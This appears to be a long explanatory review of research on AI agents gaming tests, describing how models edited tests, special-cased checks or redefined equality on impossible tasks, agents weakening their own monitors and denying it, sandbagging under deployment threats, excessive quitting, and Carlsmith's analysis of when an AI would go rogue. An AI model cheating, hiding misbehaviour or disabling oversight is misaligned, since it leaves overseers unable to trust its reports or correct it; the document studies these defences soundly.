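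The models cheated in four ways. They edited the tests, wrote code that recognised a particular test, kept a hidden count so that the same question got different answers, or redefined what "equal" meant. GPT-5, for example, once created a value that counted as equal to any text, so it matched two contradictory answers. Claude models and Qwen3-Coder edited the tests in more than 79% of their cheats on the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, while GPT-5 and o3 used each of the four methods more than 14% of the time.

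### What the exit changed

Zhong and colleagues then told agents to submit the phrase "flag_for_human_intervention" if they found an error in the task, which ended the run at once. They compared this exit with several other changes:

| Change | Cheating on altered tasks | Performance on original tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Option to stop and flag a person | GPT-5: 54% to 9%; o3: 49% to 12%; Claude Opus 4.1: much smaller effect | Relatively small loss |
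| Hidden tests | Near zero | Lower |
| Read-only tests | Lower, especially for Claude Opus 4.1 | Better than with hidden tests |
| Strict instead of loose instructions | GPT-5: 92% to 1%; o3: above 85% to 33% | No significant difference |
| One submission instead of up to ten | Average: 38% to 33% | 83% to 80% |

The figures for instructions come from the conflicting LiveCodeBench tasks, and the other figures come from SWE-bench. Stricter instructions had less effect on SWE-bench, where they lowered GPT-5's rate from 66% to 54% and Claude Opus 4.1's from 55% to 50%.

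The SWE-bench instructions already told agents to stop if they found a flawed test. But the scaffold responded to each failed submission with more feedback and a chance to try again, and agents had no action that ended the run. When GPT-5 was given one, its cheating rate fell from 54% to 9%. The new action came with an added instruction to use it, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of the action from that of the instruction.

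No single change worked best for every model. Claude Opus 4.1 rarely used the exit, but it cheated mostly by editing tests, which read-only files prevent. Read-only tests left all the other methods open, including GPT-5's redefinition of "equal". Hiding the tests nearly eliminated successful cheating but also removed information that honest programmers use.

Feedback and the chance to resubmit let an agent fix an honest mistake, but on an impossible task each failure is further evidence that honest work will not pass. A way to stop lets a designer keep the feedback for sound tasks without forcing the agent to continue on broken ones.

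### Newer models and unused exits

All eight models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer models still cheat. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, detected a higher rate of cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any public model it had tested with the same scaffold. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that the model did something a reasonable user would strongly object to in about 1 in 400 real coding tasks from OpenAI's staff. OpenAI blamed this partly on "overeagerness to complete the task".

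Training can also change a model's cheating rate quickly. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) trained OpenAI's small model gpt-oss-20b in coding environments that rewarded cheating, and its cheating rate on ImpossibleBench's LiveCodeBench tasks rose from 3% to 38%. Teaching models beforehand never to game an evaluation did not prevent them from learning to cheat.

The closest 2026 counterpart to the exit experiment, *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?* (Gomez, 2026), uses different tasks. Gomez gave eight models nine programming problems that had honest solutions, but whose faulty tests could reject them. Each model attempted every problem five times under each of four conditions: with a tool for reporting the fault to an independent authority, with a written policy against cheating, with both, and with neither.

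Agents cheated in 23.6% of runs with neither measure, 15.0% with the tool alone, 9.7% with the policy alone and 5.3% with both. The combination reduced cheating to zero in six models, and all the remaining cheating came from Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Gemini 3.5 Flash cheated more with either measure alone than with neither. Across all models, agents solved 50.6% of problems correctly with neither measure and 52.5% with both, a difference well within chance.

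The reporting tool seems to have replaced cheating rather than just documented it, since 152 of the 154 reports came from runs with no cheating. The reports were also useful for repairing the tests, because 153 of them identified the actual fault. However, the study covers only nine problems from one source, and only models that cheated in at least 8% of runs to begin with. The prompt also described reporting as "always preferable to gaming the tests", so part of the tool's effect may come from that advice.

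Even without the tool, an agent could have mentioned the fault in its final answer, but agents often noticed the fault and did not report it. Across all conditions, they raised a concern about the tests in their visible reasoning or code comments in 44.3% of runs, but did so in their submitted answers in only 11.8%.

Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues (2025), in *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself*, also found that agents with the option to quit don't always use it. They tested 12 models on 144 simulated tasks with vague instructions, such as giving a named person access to a house when several people had that name. Telling agents that they could quit at any time raised their average safety score by 0.17 on a scale from 0 to 3. Requiring them to quit under specific conditions raised it by 0.40. An agent had to quit if it could not rule out harm from any of its next actions, needed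 more information about the task or the situation, or knew too little to judge the consequences.

An exit helps less when honest work is possible but cheating is easier. *BAITBENCH* (2026) planted optional shortcuts in data-analysis tasks, and seven frontier agents took them in 57.1% of runs. Prompts that stressed valid work lowered the rate by only 6.2 percentage points. *EvilGenie* (2025), the source of Gomez's problems, also found some cheating on tasks with sound tests. In these cases the agent has no broken task to report, so the designer has to make the shortcut harder or less rewarding.

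### When doing nothing does harm

Research on side effects uses inaction as a standard for judging what an agent has done. The aim is to stop an agent from causing needless damage, such as breaking a vase on its way across a room, without listing every kind of damage. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, write the agent's total reward as

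task reward − *β* × *d*(actual state, baseline state),

where *d* measures how far the two states differ and *β* sets the size of the penalty. The designer has to choose the baseline, and a poor choice creates new problems.

If the baseline is the starting state, the agent may prevent changes unrelated to its task. In one simulation, a conveyor belt carries sushi to a hungry customer, and an agent with this baseline can earn more reward by taking the dish off the belt, because eating it is irreversible. Another baseline is the state that would have resulted if the agent had never acted. This fixes the sushi problem but can undo the agent's work when its task is to rescue a vase from the end of a belt. The vase would have broken without the agent, so the agent collects its reward and then puts the vase back to break.

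The baseline can also affect whether a person can stop the agent. In a third simulation, the agent could disable an off switch that would otherwise end its task early. With the never-acted baseline, the agent disabled the switch when penalties counted only lost options, but not when they counted any change in its options.

*Stepwise inaction* avoids both the sushi and vase problems by comparing each action with doing nothing at that moment. *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2019) points out that not acting therefore never incurs a penalty. The agent can stop safely at any step, as long as inaction is harmless.

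Doing nothing isn't always safe. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of an agent driving on a winding road, where doing nothing leads to a crash. If the agent's side effects are measured against that crash, spilling coffee in the car counts as no damage, so the agent has no reason to avoid it. A better baseline would be to keep following the road, but designers have to work out such a baseline separately for each kind of task.

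Software can also reach a point where stopping does harm. Suppose an agent is moving 10,000 customer records to a new database and deletes each old record as soon as it has copied it. If it stops after 6,000, neither database is complete, and any program that reads only one of them will miss some customers.

The company can change the procedure so that stopping is safe for longer. The agent first copies every record to the new database while the old one stays in use. It then checks the copy, switches programs to the new database in one reversible step, and deletes the old records only after a waiting period. Until the switch, the agent can stop without affecting customers. If customers change their records during the copying, the agent must copy those changes too.

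### Handing control to a simpler program

Engineers have long built aircraft and robots that cannot safely be switched off while operating. Their solution, the *Simplex architecture*, pairs a capable but not fully verified controller with a simple backup. A third program, the decision module, monitors the system and passes control to the backup before the system becomes unsafe. *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) compares this to a driving instructor's car with two steering wheels and two sets of brakes.

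The backup can do something other than stop. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) gives the example of Auto GCAS, a system that prevents aircraft from flying into the ground. Its backup rolls the aircraft and pulls up.

The hardest part is deciding when to switch. One method, which *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) describes, is to ask what would happen if the complex controller acted for one more interval and the backup then took over for good. Suppose a car travels at 20 metres per second and its backup can slow it by 5 metres per second every second. It needs

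20² / (2 × 5) = 40 metres

to stop. If the decision module checks every half-second and the car never exceeds this speed, it covers at most 10 metres between checks. With 52 metres of clear road, the complex controller can continue, because at least 42 will remain at the next check. With 48 metres, only 38 might remain, so the backup has to brake now.

A backup action has to lead to a state that is safe to remain in. Stopping in its lane keeps a car from hitting what is in front of it, but in fast traffic this may cause a collision from behind. Steering to the hard shoulder would be a more suitable backup, but it requires the decision module to check that the shoulder is free and within reach.

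The guarantee also depends on the backup and the decision module running correctly. The original design protects only against faults in the complex controller, so if all three run on one computer, a single failure can disable them all. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) relaxes one requirement by checking the backup's planned actions during operation instead of verifying the whole backup in advance. In the paper's simulations, neural networks kept groups of F-16 aircraft from colliding even though the networks sometimes issued unsafe commands.

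According to *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025), control can return to the complex controller once the system is safe and stable. But if the module switches away from it too readily, the system loses much of the performance that justified using it. Some later versions of the architecture try to reduce unnecessary switches.

For the agent moving customer records, the backup could be a short script that switches every program back to the old database. The company can test such a script far more thoroughly than a language model. The script has to run with its own credentials and outside the agent's sandbox, because an agent that can edit it can break it.

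### Failing closed or open

The designer also has to decide what happens when a safeguard breaks. A safeguard *fails closed* if its breakdown blocks the action it was checking and *fails open* if the action goes ahead. Microsoft's agent in effect failed open when it lost its logging service after three of five safety checks and shut down a machine anyway. Failing closed extends the rule of fail-safe defaults to breakdowns, since the agent gets no access unless a working check grants it.

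To choose between them, the designer can compare two expected losses. Let *q* be the chance that an unchecked action is harmful, *H* the loss if it is, and *B* the loss from blocking a harmless action. Failing closed is better when

*q* × *H* > (1 − *q*) × *B*.

Suppose the monitor goes down while an agent is about to delete a database, with *q* = 0.01, *H* = 1,000 and *B* = 5. The expected loss is 10 if the agent continues and 4.95 if it is blocked, so the safeguard should fail closed. If the agent only wants to read a public web page, *H* might be 10. The expected loss from continuing is then 0.1, so the safeguard can fail open. If the agent is halfway through the badly designed move of customer records, *H* might again be 1,000, but *B* might be 50. Blocking the agent then has an expected loss of 49.5, compared with 10 for letting it finish.

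The right choice therefore depends on the action and on how far the work has gone, so a single setting for the whole agent will often be wrong. *q* should be the chance of harm *given that the monitor is down*, because an attacker may have disabled the monitor, or the agent itself may have weakened it, as in the two cases that OpenAI reported in October 2026. If *q* is 0.1 instead of 0.01, stopping is better even for the half-finished move, with a loss of 45 against 100 for continuing.

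Since the break-in, when a monitor raises one of the most severe alerts, OpenAI's responders are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. A fast agent can do a lot in that time, and OpenAI says it eventually aims to make shutdown fully automatic for severe problems.

### An exit that is too easy

If an agent is rewarded for stopping and faces no penalty for it, it may abandon work that it could have done. In Bonagiri and colleagues' tests, the strict prompt led Claude Sonnet 4 to quit 72% of tasks with almost no loss in its helpfulness score. GPT-4o quit 58% of tasks, but its helpfulness score fell from 1.16 to 0.85. The tasks were deliberately risky, so frequent quitting may have been appropriate, but the same prompt could make an agent nearly useless in ordinary office work.

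A test that counts only refusals would reward this behaviour. Liu and colleagues therefore gave each task a near-identical partner that the agent should complete, and counted a pair only if the agent handled both correctly. An agent that always stops or always acts scores zero. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, handled 59.5% of pairs correctly. Claude Opus 4.7 handled 59.4%, but with a different balance of mistakes:

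| Model | Completed tasks it should complete | Declined tasks it should decline |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.5% | 65.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.5% | 79.0% |
| Average of 17 models | 80.6% | 59.1% |

Making the option to stop more attractive would probably help most models, which still act too readily, but it might do more harm than good for Claude Opus 4.7.

The opening example shows how attractive the exit should be. Cheating scores 2.5 and an honest attempt at a sound task scores 6. If the exit pays 4, the agent works on sound tasks and stops on broken ones. If it pays 2, the agent cheats on broken tasks, and if it pays 7, a single choice between working and stopping favours stopping even on sound tasks. The exit's payoff *E* therefore has to satisfy

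2.5 < *E* < 6.

The designer can set *E* higher if the agent can stop throughout the task, even after an honest attempt has failed, rather than only at the beginning. Trying first is then worth 0.8 × 10 − 2 + 0.2 × *E*, which exceeds *E* as long as *E* is below 7.5.

The lower limit on the exit's reward depends on how often the monitor catches cheating. On ImpossibleBench's SWE-bench tasks, language models acting as monitors caught between 42% and 65% of cheats, compared with between 86% and 89% on LiveCodeBench. If the monitor in the example catches 42%, cheating scores 0.58 × 10 − 1 = 4.8, so an exit reward of 4 no longer prevents it. If it catches only 15%, cheating scores 7.5 and no exit reward works. The designer then has to make cheating harder, for example with read-only tests, before an exit can help.

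Hard tasks cause another problem. With a 25% chance of honest success, the agent tries the task before stopping only if *E* is below 10 − 2/0.25 = 2, which is less than the payoff from cheating. A fixed payoff high enough to prevent cheating therefore also leads the agent to abandon some hard tasks it might have solved.

One remedy is to reward the agent for stopping only when its reason turns out to be correct. OpenAI is expanding the use of graders that reward models for correctly identifying broken tasks, asking for clarification or stopping safely when necessary. Suppose an agent that reports a broken task earns a reward of 4 if the task really is broken and 0 otherwise. If the agent is 90% sure, the expected reward for reporting is 3.6, so it reports the task. If it is 10% sure, the expected reward is 0.4, so it keeps working on any task it has a fair chance of solving.

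But the agent may also be given a sound task that is too hard for it. A false report then earns nothing, honest work will fail, and cheating again scores highest at 2.5. To prevent that, the designer also has to reward the agent for honestly admitting that it could not do the task, much as an exam can give some credit for "I don't know".

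## Rewarding honest reports and admitted uncertainty

Most tests of language models give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing never scores worse than admitting ignorance and sometimes scores better. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* gives the example of a model that does not know someone's birthday. If it names a date at random, it has a 1 in 365 chance of earning a point, and over thousands of questions such guesses can put it ahead of a more careful model.

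Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that this scoring is one reason models keep making confident false statements, or *hallucinations*. They examined ten influential benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for admitting uncertainty, including SWE-bench, the source of many of the coding tasks in ImpossibleBench. The tenth gave partial credit, but under its grading guide "I don't know" might still rank below a fair answer containing a hallucination. Developers use such scores to choose between models and training methods, so the scoring can influence a model even if nobody uses it directly as a reward.

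Wrong answers also come from *pretraining*, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern that it could learn. Kalai and colleagues prove, for a simplified setting, that if 20% of the birthdays in the text appear exactly once, the model can be expected to get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong after this stage, even if the text contains no errors. Later training could teach the model to say "I don't know" about those birthdays, but this would lower its score on most benchmarks.

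### Charging for wrong answers

Some school exams discourage guessing by deducting marks for wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues propose the same for language models. The question tells the model to answer only if it is more than *t* confident. A right answer earns 1, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*). If the model has a chance *p* of being right, an answer is worth on average

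*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*),

which is above zero exactly when *p* is greater than *t*.

Suppose *t* is 0.75, so that a wrong answer loses 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. (The 2025 paper gives this penalty as 2, which does not match its formula.) A model that is 60% confident has an expected score of 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 if it answers, so saying "I don't know" is better. Without a penalty for errors, the expected score for answering would be +0.6. A threshold of 0.5 corresponds to a penalty of 1, and a threshold of 0.9 to a penalty of 9.

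A designer can get the same effect by rewarding the model for admitting uncertainty. If a right answer scores 1, a wrong one 0 and "I don't know" 0.75, the model with 60% confidence has an expected score of 0.6 from answering, which is less than the certain 0.75 from admitting uncertainty. The same kind of comparison set the reward for stopping safely during a task.

Either version works only as well as the model estimates its chance of being right. A model that puts that chance at 80%, but is right only 60% of the time, will answer at a threshold of 0.75 and lose an average of 0.6 points per question.

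### Telling the model the rule

Researchers had penalised wrong answers before, but usually without including the penalty in the prompt. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, argue for stating the scoring rule in the question. A mistake about an acronym matters less than one about how many people a lift can carry, and a model has no basis for setting its level of caution without information about how much an error matters. If the question includes the rule, the same model can guess when guessing is harmless and abstain when it is not.

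One example uses SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost all of them and got more than three-quarters wrong. Its accuracy was still slightly higher than that of GPT-5-mini, which made many fewer errors because it often declined to answer. When the questions included the scoring rule, GPT-5-mini was more accurate than o4-mini.

Kalai and colleagues then tested whether the scoring rule affects which safeguards look worthwhile. They used a simple safeguard in which the model answers each question twice and says "I don't know" if the answers disagree. The first two columns of figures show the share of right answers when the prompt doesn't mention scoring. The last two show the average score when the prompt includes the rule and the model loses 1 point for each error.

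| Model | Accuracy without the check | Accuracy with the check | Score without the check | Score with the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

The check reduced errors in every model, but it also lowered accuracy, so a developer competing on an accuracy leaderboard would leave it out. Under the stated penalty for errors, the check raised all four scores. It even helped slightly when the stated penalty was zero, because the researchers then had the model pick the better of its two answers instead of abstaining.

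Stating the rule also changed the models' behaviour without the check. With a penalty of 1, GPT-5 scored 0.05 when the question did not mention the penalty and 0.18 when it did. Grok 4's score rose from 0.02 to 0.22. Models abstained more often as the stated threshold rose.

However, they did not abstain often enough. With penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the check, so a program that answered "I don't know" every time would have beaten them. A negative score at a penalty of 3 means the model was right on fewer than 75% of the questions it chose to answer, although each question included an instruction to answer only when more than 75% confident.

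All four models date from 2025, and newer ones may judge their confidence better. The experiment also changed only the questions and the scoring, so it does not show how a model would behave after training under such a rule. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that people rarely state a confidence threshold when they ask a question. A model that is cautious only when the prompt mentions a penalty would still guess in ordinary use.

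### A second output with its own reward

A grader can penalise only the wrong answers it recognises. A coding agent that passes its tests by cheating gets full marks, and the developer may never find out. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a way to reward the model for admitting such behaviour.

After the model has answered, the developer's software sends it a further instruction asking for a *confession*. This is a report with three parts:

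- the instructions and goals, stated or implied, that the answer should have satisfied;
- an assessment of whether it satisfied each one;
- any uncertainties or difficult judgement calls.

During training, a separate model scores the confession for completeness and accuracy. This score affects the reward for the confession but not the reward for the main answer, so a model that cheated on a test can admit it and keep the points it gained by cheating.

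The judge does not need an answer key showing whether the model broke a rule, so developers can use the method in ordinary training tasks as well as in traps built to catch misbehaviour. This makes the model less likely to learn that honesty matters only in traps.

OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking this way and tested it on tasks designed to provoke misbehaviour, such as cheating, breaking instructions and inventing facts. On average, the model broke an instruction and failed to confess in 4.4% of cases. Going by OpenAI's wording, this is a share of all answers, including those in which the model behaved well. If the model misbehaved in half its answers, for example, it would have failed to confess about 9% of its violations. OpenAI attributes nearly all the missed confessions to confusion, because the instructions were ambiguous or the model did not notice its mistake.

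OpenAI presents confessions as a tool for monitoring rather than prevention, and they do not make cheating less rewarding. They could still help prevent it indirectly. In the online discussion of the method, one commenter suggested treating confessions as bug reports about the training tasks. A developer who learns that a model passed a test by a trick can fix the test so that the trick no longer earns a reward.

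### Why honesty might be the easier answer

A model that can trick the judge of its main answer might also be able to trick the judge of its confession. Barak, Wu and colleagues accept this in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (2026), but argue that confessing truthfully is usually the easiest way to earn the confession reward.

Their example is a hard programming task on which an honest solution has a 10% chance of passing and a trick has a 50% chance of fooling the grader. A model trained to maximise its score will use the trick. It then has to write a confession. Let *f* be the chance that the judge accepts a false denial, and *v* the chance that it accepts a true admission. If both earn the same reward when accepted, honesty pays better when

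*v* > *f*.

Suppose the judge accepts a false denial 50% of the time and a true admission 80% of the time. If either earns 1 point when accepted, admitting earns 0.8 points on average and denying earns 0.5. Whether the honest solution would have worked no longer affects which report earns more. The model only has to show how it tricked the grader, and the judge only has to check that claim, which is easier than searching the whole answer for faults.

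This argument depends on keeping the two rewards separate. Suppose the trick earned 10 points. With separate rewards, the model averages a total of 10.8 if it admits the trick and 10.5 if it denies it. If the model lost the 10 points by admitting the trick, its total would be only 0.8, and it would learn to deny using tricks.

Barak and colleagues also expect serious and deliberate misbehaviour to be the easiest kind to confess, because the model knows what it did and can point to the evidence. A model that misread an instruction does not know it has anything to report.

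### A judge that could not count

OpenAI tested the argument by training a model with a deliberately weak judge. The tasks set a word count for each sentence, and the judge was bad at counting. In one task, the model had to write a letter from a famous chef, with sentences alternating between 12 and 18 words. The model wrote in its private reasoning that the counts might not be exact, then put "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence regardless of its real length.

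Tricks like this worked, and during training the judge became worse at detecting answers that broke the rules. The same weak judge scored the confessions, yet they became more accurate. By the end, the model confessed nearly 100% of the time when it had broken the rules. For the chef's letter, it confessed that it had labelled the sentences but had not met the required lengths.

Barak and colleagues attribute the difference to effort. Writing sentences of an exact length was hard for the model, while admitting failure was easy, and even a poor judge could confirm the failure once the model had pointed it out. The experiment supports their argument in a case that suits it well, since anyone can check a word count. It provides little evidence about misbehaviour that is hard to explain or verify.

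### Before and after training

In their January 2026 follow-up, Barak and colleagues compared confessions from before and after a newer, somewhat improved version of the training. They used several tests unlike the training tasks, each with its own definition of bad behaviour. A separate model then sorted the confessions into five groups, according to whether they:

1. named the bad behaviour as a failure to meet an objective;
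2. mentioned it without calling it a failure;
3. said they were unsure whether it had happened;
4. left it out;
5. denied it.

When the model had misbehaved, its confessions were much more likely to admit it after training and less likely to express uncertainty. When it had not misbehaved, most confessions were already correct before training, and training made little difference. This second result suggests that the model did not simply become readier to accuse itself, since false admissions should then have risen noticeably too.

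In one test, by contrast, fewer confessions fell into the first group after training. The test examined *sandbagging*, or deliberate underperformance, by telling the model that its developers would not deploy it if it scored above 50%. Barak and colleagues read the confessions and found that most of the apparent failures were borderline. The model admitted submitting wrong answers but did not say it had done so to stay below 50%.

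A commenter on Barak, Wu and colleagues' post found this more worrying than they did. Earlier experiments had shown that at least one OpenAI model underperformed because of the threatened consequences, so a confession that leaves out the reason omits the most important fact. The commenter was concerned that training might improve reports of ordinary cheating while making other kinds of misbehaviour harder to see. Developers have a commercial reason to notice cheating, since it makes their models less useful, but they might not notice if reports of other misbehaviour got worse.

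The authors replied that confessions are currently better at revealing what a model did than why it did it. A model may be unable to identify everything that influenced its behaviour, and finding out usually takes an experiment, such as repeating the task without the threat. They agreed that the result needed more study before OpenAI deployed confessions.

For this reason, Barak and colleagues recommend using confessions alongside a model's *chain of thought*, the reasoning it writes before answering. A confession covers the questions included in its format, whereas the chain of thought may contain something nobody thought to ask about. In an early comparison, monitoring programs often did worse with the model's confessions than with its reasoning, though confessions helped in some cases. Many of those tests looked for subtle influences on an answer rather than rule-breaking, so they were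 not an ideal test of confessions. An advantage of confessions is that they also worked when the model answered without writing any reasoning.

### When hiding something pays

The most precise objection in the discussion concerns tampering that is hard to detect and hard to explain. Suppose a model has subtly interfered with a measurement. It can report this, or it can report only a few minor faults. The commenter supposed that the judge would notice the omission 0.1% of the time, but would misunderstand a report of the tampering and mark it as inaccurate 5% of the time.

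With 1 point for an accepted confession and 0 for a rejected one, the two options are worth:

- report the tampering: 0.95
- leave it out: 0.999

The model learns to leave it out. This is consistent with Barak and colleagues' reasoning, because their condition fails when *f* is 0.999 and *v* is 0.95, as they are here. The result would reverse only if the judge noticed hidden tampering more than 5% of the time, fifty times as often as in the example.

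The authors answered that they were exploring ways to strengthen the judge, for instance by letting it use more computing power than the model it judges. They were also adding a heavy penalty for omitting any tampering or judgement call. In the example, a penalty of *P* points for a detected omission makes hiding worth 0.999 − 0.001 × *P*, which is below 0.95 only if *P* is greater than 49. The penalty therefore has to be very large when detection is this rare, and no penalty is large enough if the judge never notices the tampering.

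The commenter had instead proposed a bonus that grows with the seriousness of the worst thing the model accurately confesses. A bonus does not depend on catching omissions. If the chance of being understood is 95%, a bonus of about 0.05 points is enough to make honesty the better choice, but if the chance is 20%, the bonus has to be about 4 points, four times the ordinary reward. The commenter thought this would cover most blatant cheating but perhaps not deliberate underperformance on tasks where quality is a matter of opinion. A large bonus would also give the model an incentive to invent serious offences, so the judge would have to be good at rejecting false admissions.

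The authors also reply that a model can give an honest confession without knowing which response was right. If a safety policy does not make clear whether the model should answer a request, choosing the right response may be difficult, but the model can always report that it faced a difficult choice. Training can reward that report every time, even if the judge does not know the right answer either.

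### Telling the truth or predicting the judge

Some commenters doubted that training on a judge's verdicts teaches honesty. When the judge is right, an agent earns the same reward for describing what happened as for saying what a person reading the transcript would probably conclude. But when something is wrong that the person would miss, saying what the person would conclude earns the reward, and describing what happened may not. Alignment researchers had posed this problem several years earlier under the name *eliciting latent knowledge*, and one commenter complained that the work on confessions had not addressed it.

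Barak and colleagues accepted that a model that knew exactly what the judge would believe might learn to say it. Without that knowledge, each false statement is a risk, and admitting a fault with evidence is safer. Their argument is strongest when the judge is unpredictable or better informed than the model expects. Another commenter was hopeful because models may already have learned from human writing what an honest account looks like. Training would then only need to strengthen an existing tendency, and occasional mistakes by the judge might not matter. A third replied that this is true of random mistakes, but not of mistakes that always favour the same kind of falsehood.

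Developers could test rewards for honest reports by planting subtle opportunities to cheat in training tasks. Since they know where each opportunity is, they can reward the model for reporting a cheat that an ordinary judge would miss. It is unclear whether the model would also report cheating when the opportunity was not planted, especially if it can recognise the planted ones.

The confession reward also exists only in training, and a capable model may be able to tell when it is gone. The authors hope that honesty will have become a reflex by then. They compared this to training a model to write an exclamation mark after the word "apple" until it can't do otherwise. A model with such a reflex might still try to get around it, for example by adding misleading text to its own context before the confession, and they said nobody yet knew how to prevent this. One of the OpenAI agents that weakened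 their own monitoring later denied it, so models outside these experiments sometimes give the false reports that confession training is meant to prevent.

OpenAI described its original experiments as a proof of concept that used relatively little computing power and data. In January 2026, Barak and colleagues still listed larger-scale training as a next step. The results so far support using confessions to find mistakes and cheating that a judge can confirm, but they do not show that the absence of a confession means the model made no mistakes and did not cheat.

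### Making cooperation worth more

Confession training rewards one kind of cooperative act. In *Controlling the options AIs can pursue*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith considers the general case of an advanced AI whose goals differ from those of the people in charge of it. He calls an option *rogue* if it involves seeking power against their wishes. The AI goes rogue if it prefers its best rogue option to its best cooperative one, so people can make this less likely by restricting its rogue options or improving its cooperative ones. Restricting rogue options is difficult if the AI can devise strategies that people would not foresee, which gives them a reason to improve its cooperative options too.

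Suppose that cooperating is worth 3 to an AI by its own standard. Going rogue has a 10% chance of success, which is worth 100, and a 90% chance of failure, which is worth −5. (These numbers are illustrative.) Going rogue scores

0.1 × 100 + 0.9 × (−5) = 5.5.

The AI therefore prefers to go rogue, but an extra reward of 3 for cooperating raises the value of cooperating to 6, so the AI prefers that instead. This works only if several conditions hold.

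The AI must want the reward, but people may not know what it values, particularly if it is hiding its goals. Carlsmith suggests offering things useful for many goals, such as computing power or more freedom to act within safe limits. Developers could also save a copy of the AI and promise to reward it later, once they have better tools for reading its motives. Or they could ask it what it wants and reward it for telling them. If they credibly promise not to punish or retrain an AI that reveals an unwelcome goal, it has less reason to keep the goal secret. This promise resembles the rule that nothing in a confession counts against the main answer.

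*The reward must depend on cooperation.* If the AI receives the extra 3 points even after a failed attempt to go rogue, failure becomes less costly and going rogue scores

0.1 × 100 + 0.9 × (−5 + 3) = 8.2,

which is more than the 6 for cooperating. The developer has to make the payment conditional on behaviour that someone can verify, either now or with better methods later. Rewarding confessions runs into the same difficulty when the judge cannot distinguish a full report from a partial one.

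*The AI must believe it will receive the reward.* If it thinks the chance is only 50%, cooperation is worth 3 + 0.5 × 3 = 4.5, and going rogue is again the better option. Here, the AI has to be more than about 83% confident for cooperation to be better. Carlsmith separates keeping the promise from giving evidence that one will keep it. He is more hopeful about the second, because a capable AI should be good at recognising a trustworthy promise. Keeping the promise is harder if the reward is due far in the future, when different people may be in charge.

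The reward must be large enough to deter the AI from going rogue, but still worth giving. If the AI always wants more resources, success might be worth 10,000 to it instead of 100. Going rogue then scores 995.5, and people would have to offer a reward of more than 992.5. They might be unable or unwilling to give that much.

A reward is more likely to secure cooperation if the AI's wants are easy to satisfy. Suppose no outcome is worth more than 10 to the AI, because a modest amount of resources gives it nearly everything it cares about. Even with a 90% chance of success, going rogue is worth only 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 5 = 8.5. A reward of 6 raises the value of cooperating to 9, which is more than the AI expects from going rogue.

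Short-term preferences have a similar advantage, because a developer can deliver a small reward today, usually at low cost, and the AI can see that it has arrived. However, Carlsmith notes that long-term goals are most likely to make an AI want to seize power, and short-term rewards do little to satisfy them. He still thinks short-term rewards are useful, since many of the tasks people want AI to do require only short-term goals, and an AI with such goals also needs a reason to cooperate.

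None of this helps much if the AI is powerful enough to easily take the reward, and everything else, for itself. Carlsmith therefore expects rewards for cooperation to work best with AI systems that can't yet take over. For both moral and practical reasons, he is wary of the opposite approach of making failed takeover attempts more painful for the AI.

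## How defaults and approval prompts steer agents and their supervisors

Rewards and penalties change what an action is worth to an agent. A default instead relies on inaction, since it takes effect unless the agent chooses another option. Defaults are one kind of *nudge*, a change in how a choice is presented that steers the chooser without removing any options.

Reviews of nudges in people typically find average effects of 6–9%, according to *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (Cherep, Ma and colleagues, 2025). These averages may be too high, since studies that find an effect are more likely to be published. They also cover many kinds of nudge, and a default can have a much larger effect in a particular setting. In one game, making an option the default raised the share of people who chose it from 51% to 88%.

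### A game with hidden prizes

In *AI agents are sensitive to nudges*, Cherep, Maes and Singh (2026) had 14 language models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google play that game and compared them with the people who had played it in an earlier study. The player sees a table in which each column is a basket and each row is a kind of prize with a known value. Each cell shows how many prizes of that kind the basket holds. The cells start out hidden, and opening one usually deducts 2 points. The player then picks a basket and earns its total value minus the points deducted for opening cells.

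In half of the games that tested defaults, the program began by offering one basket, which the player could accept or decline. It always offered the basket with the most prizes, whatever they were worth. That is often a good choice, but not in this example:

| | Basket 1 | Basket 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Prize A, 20 points each | 3 | 7 |
| Prize B, 10 points each | 9 | 4 |
| Number of prizes | 12 | 11 |
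| Total value | 150 | 180 |

The program would offer basket 1. A player who declined it and opened all four cells would spend 8 points to find a basket worth 30 points more.

GPT-4o, GPT-4o Mini, Claude 3 Haiku and o3 Mini chose the default basket every time, and GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-5 Mini did so 99% of the time. People chose a different basket in 12% of games. The stronger reasoning models, including GPT-5, o3, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro, did not differ significantly from people.

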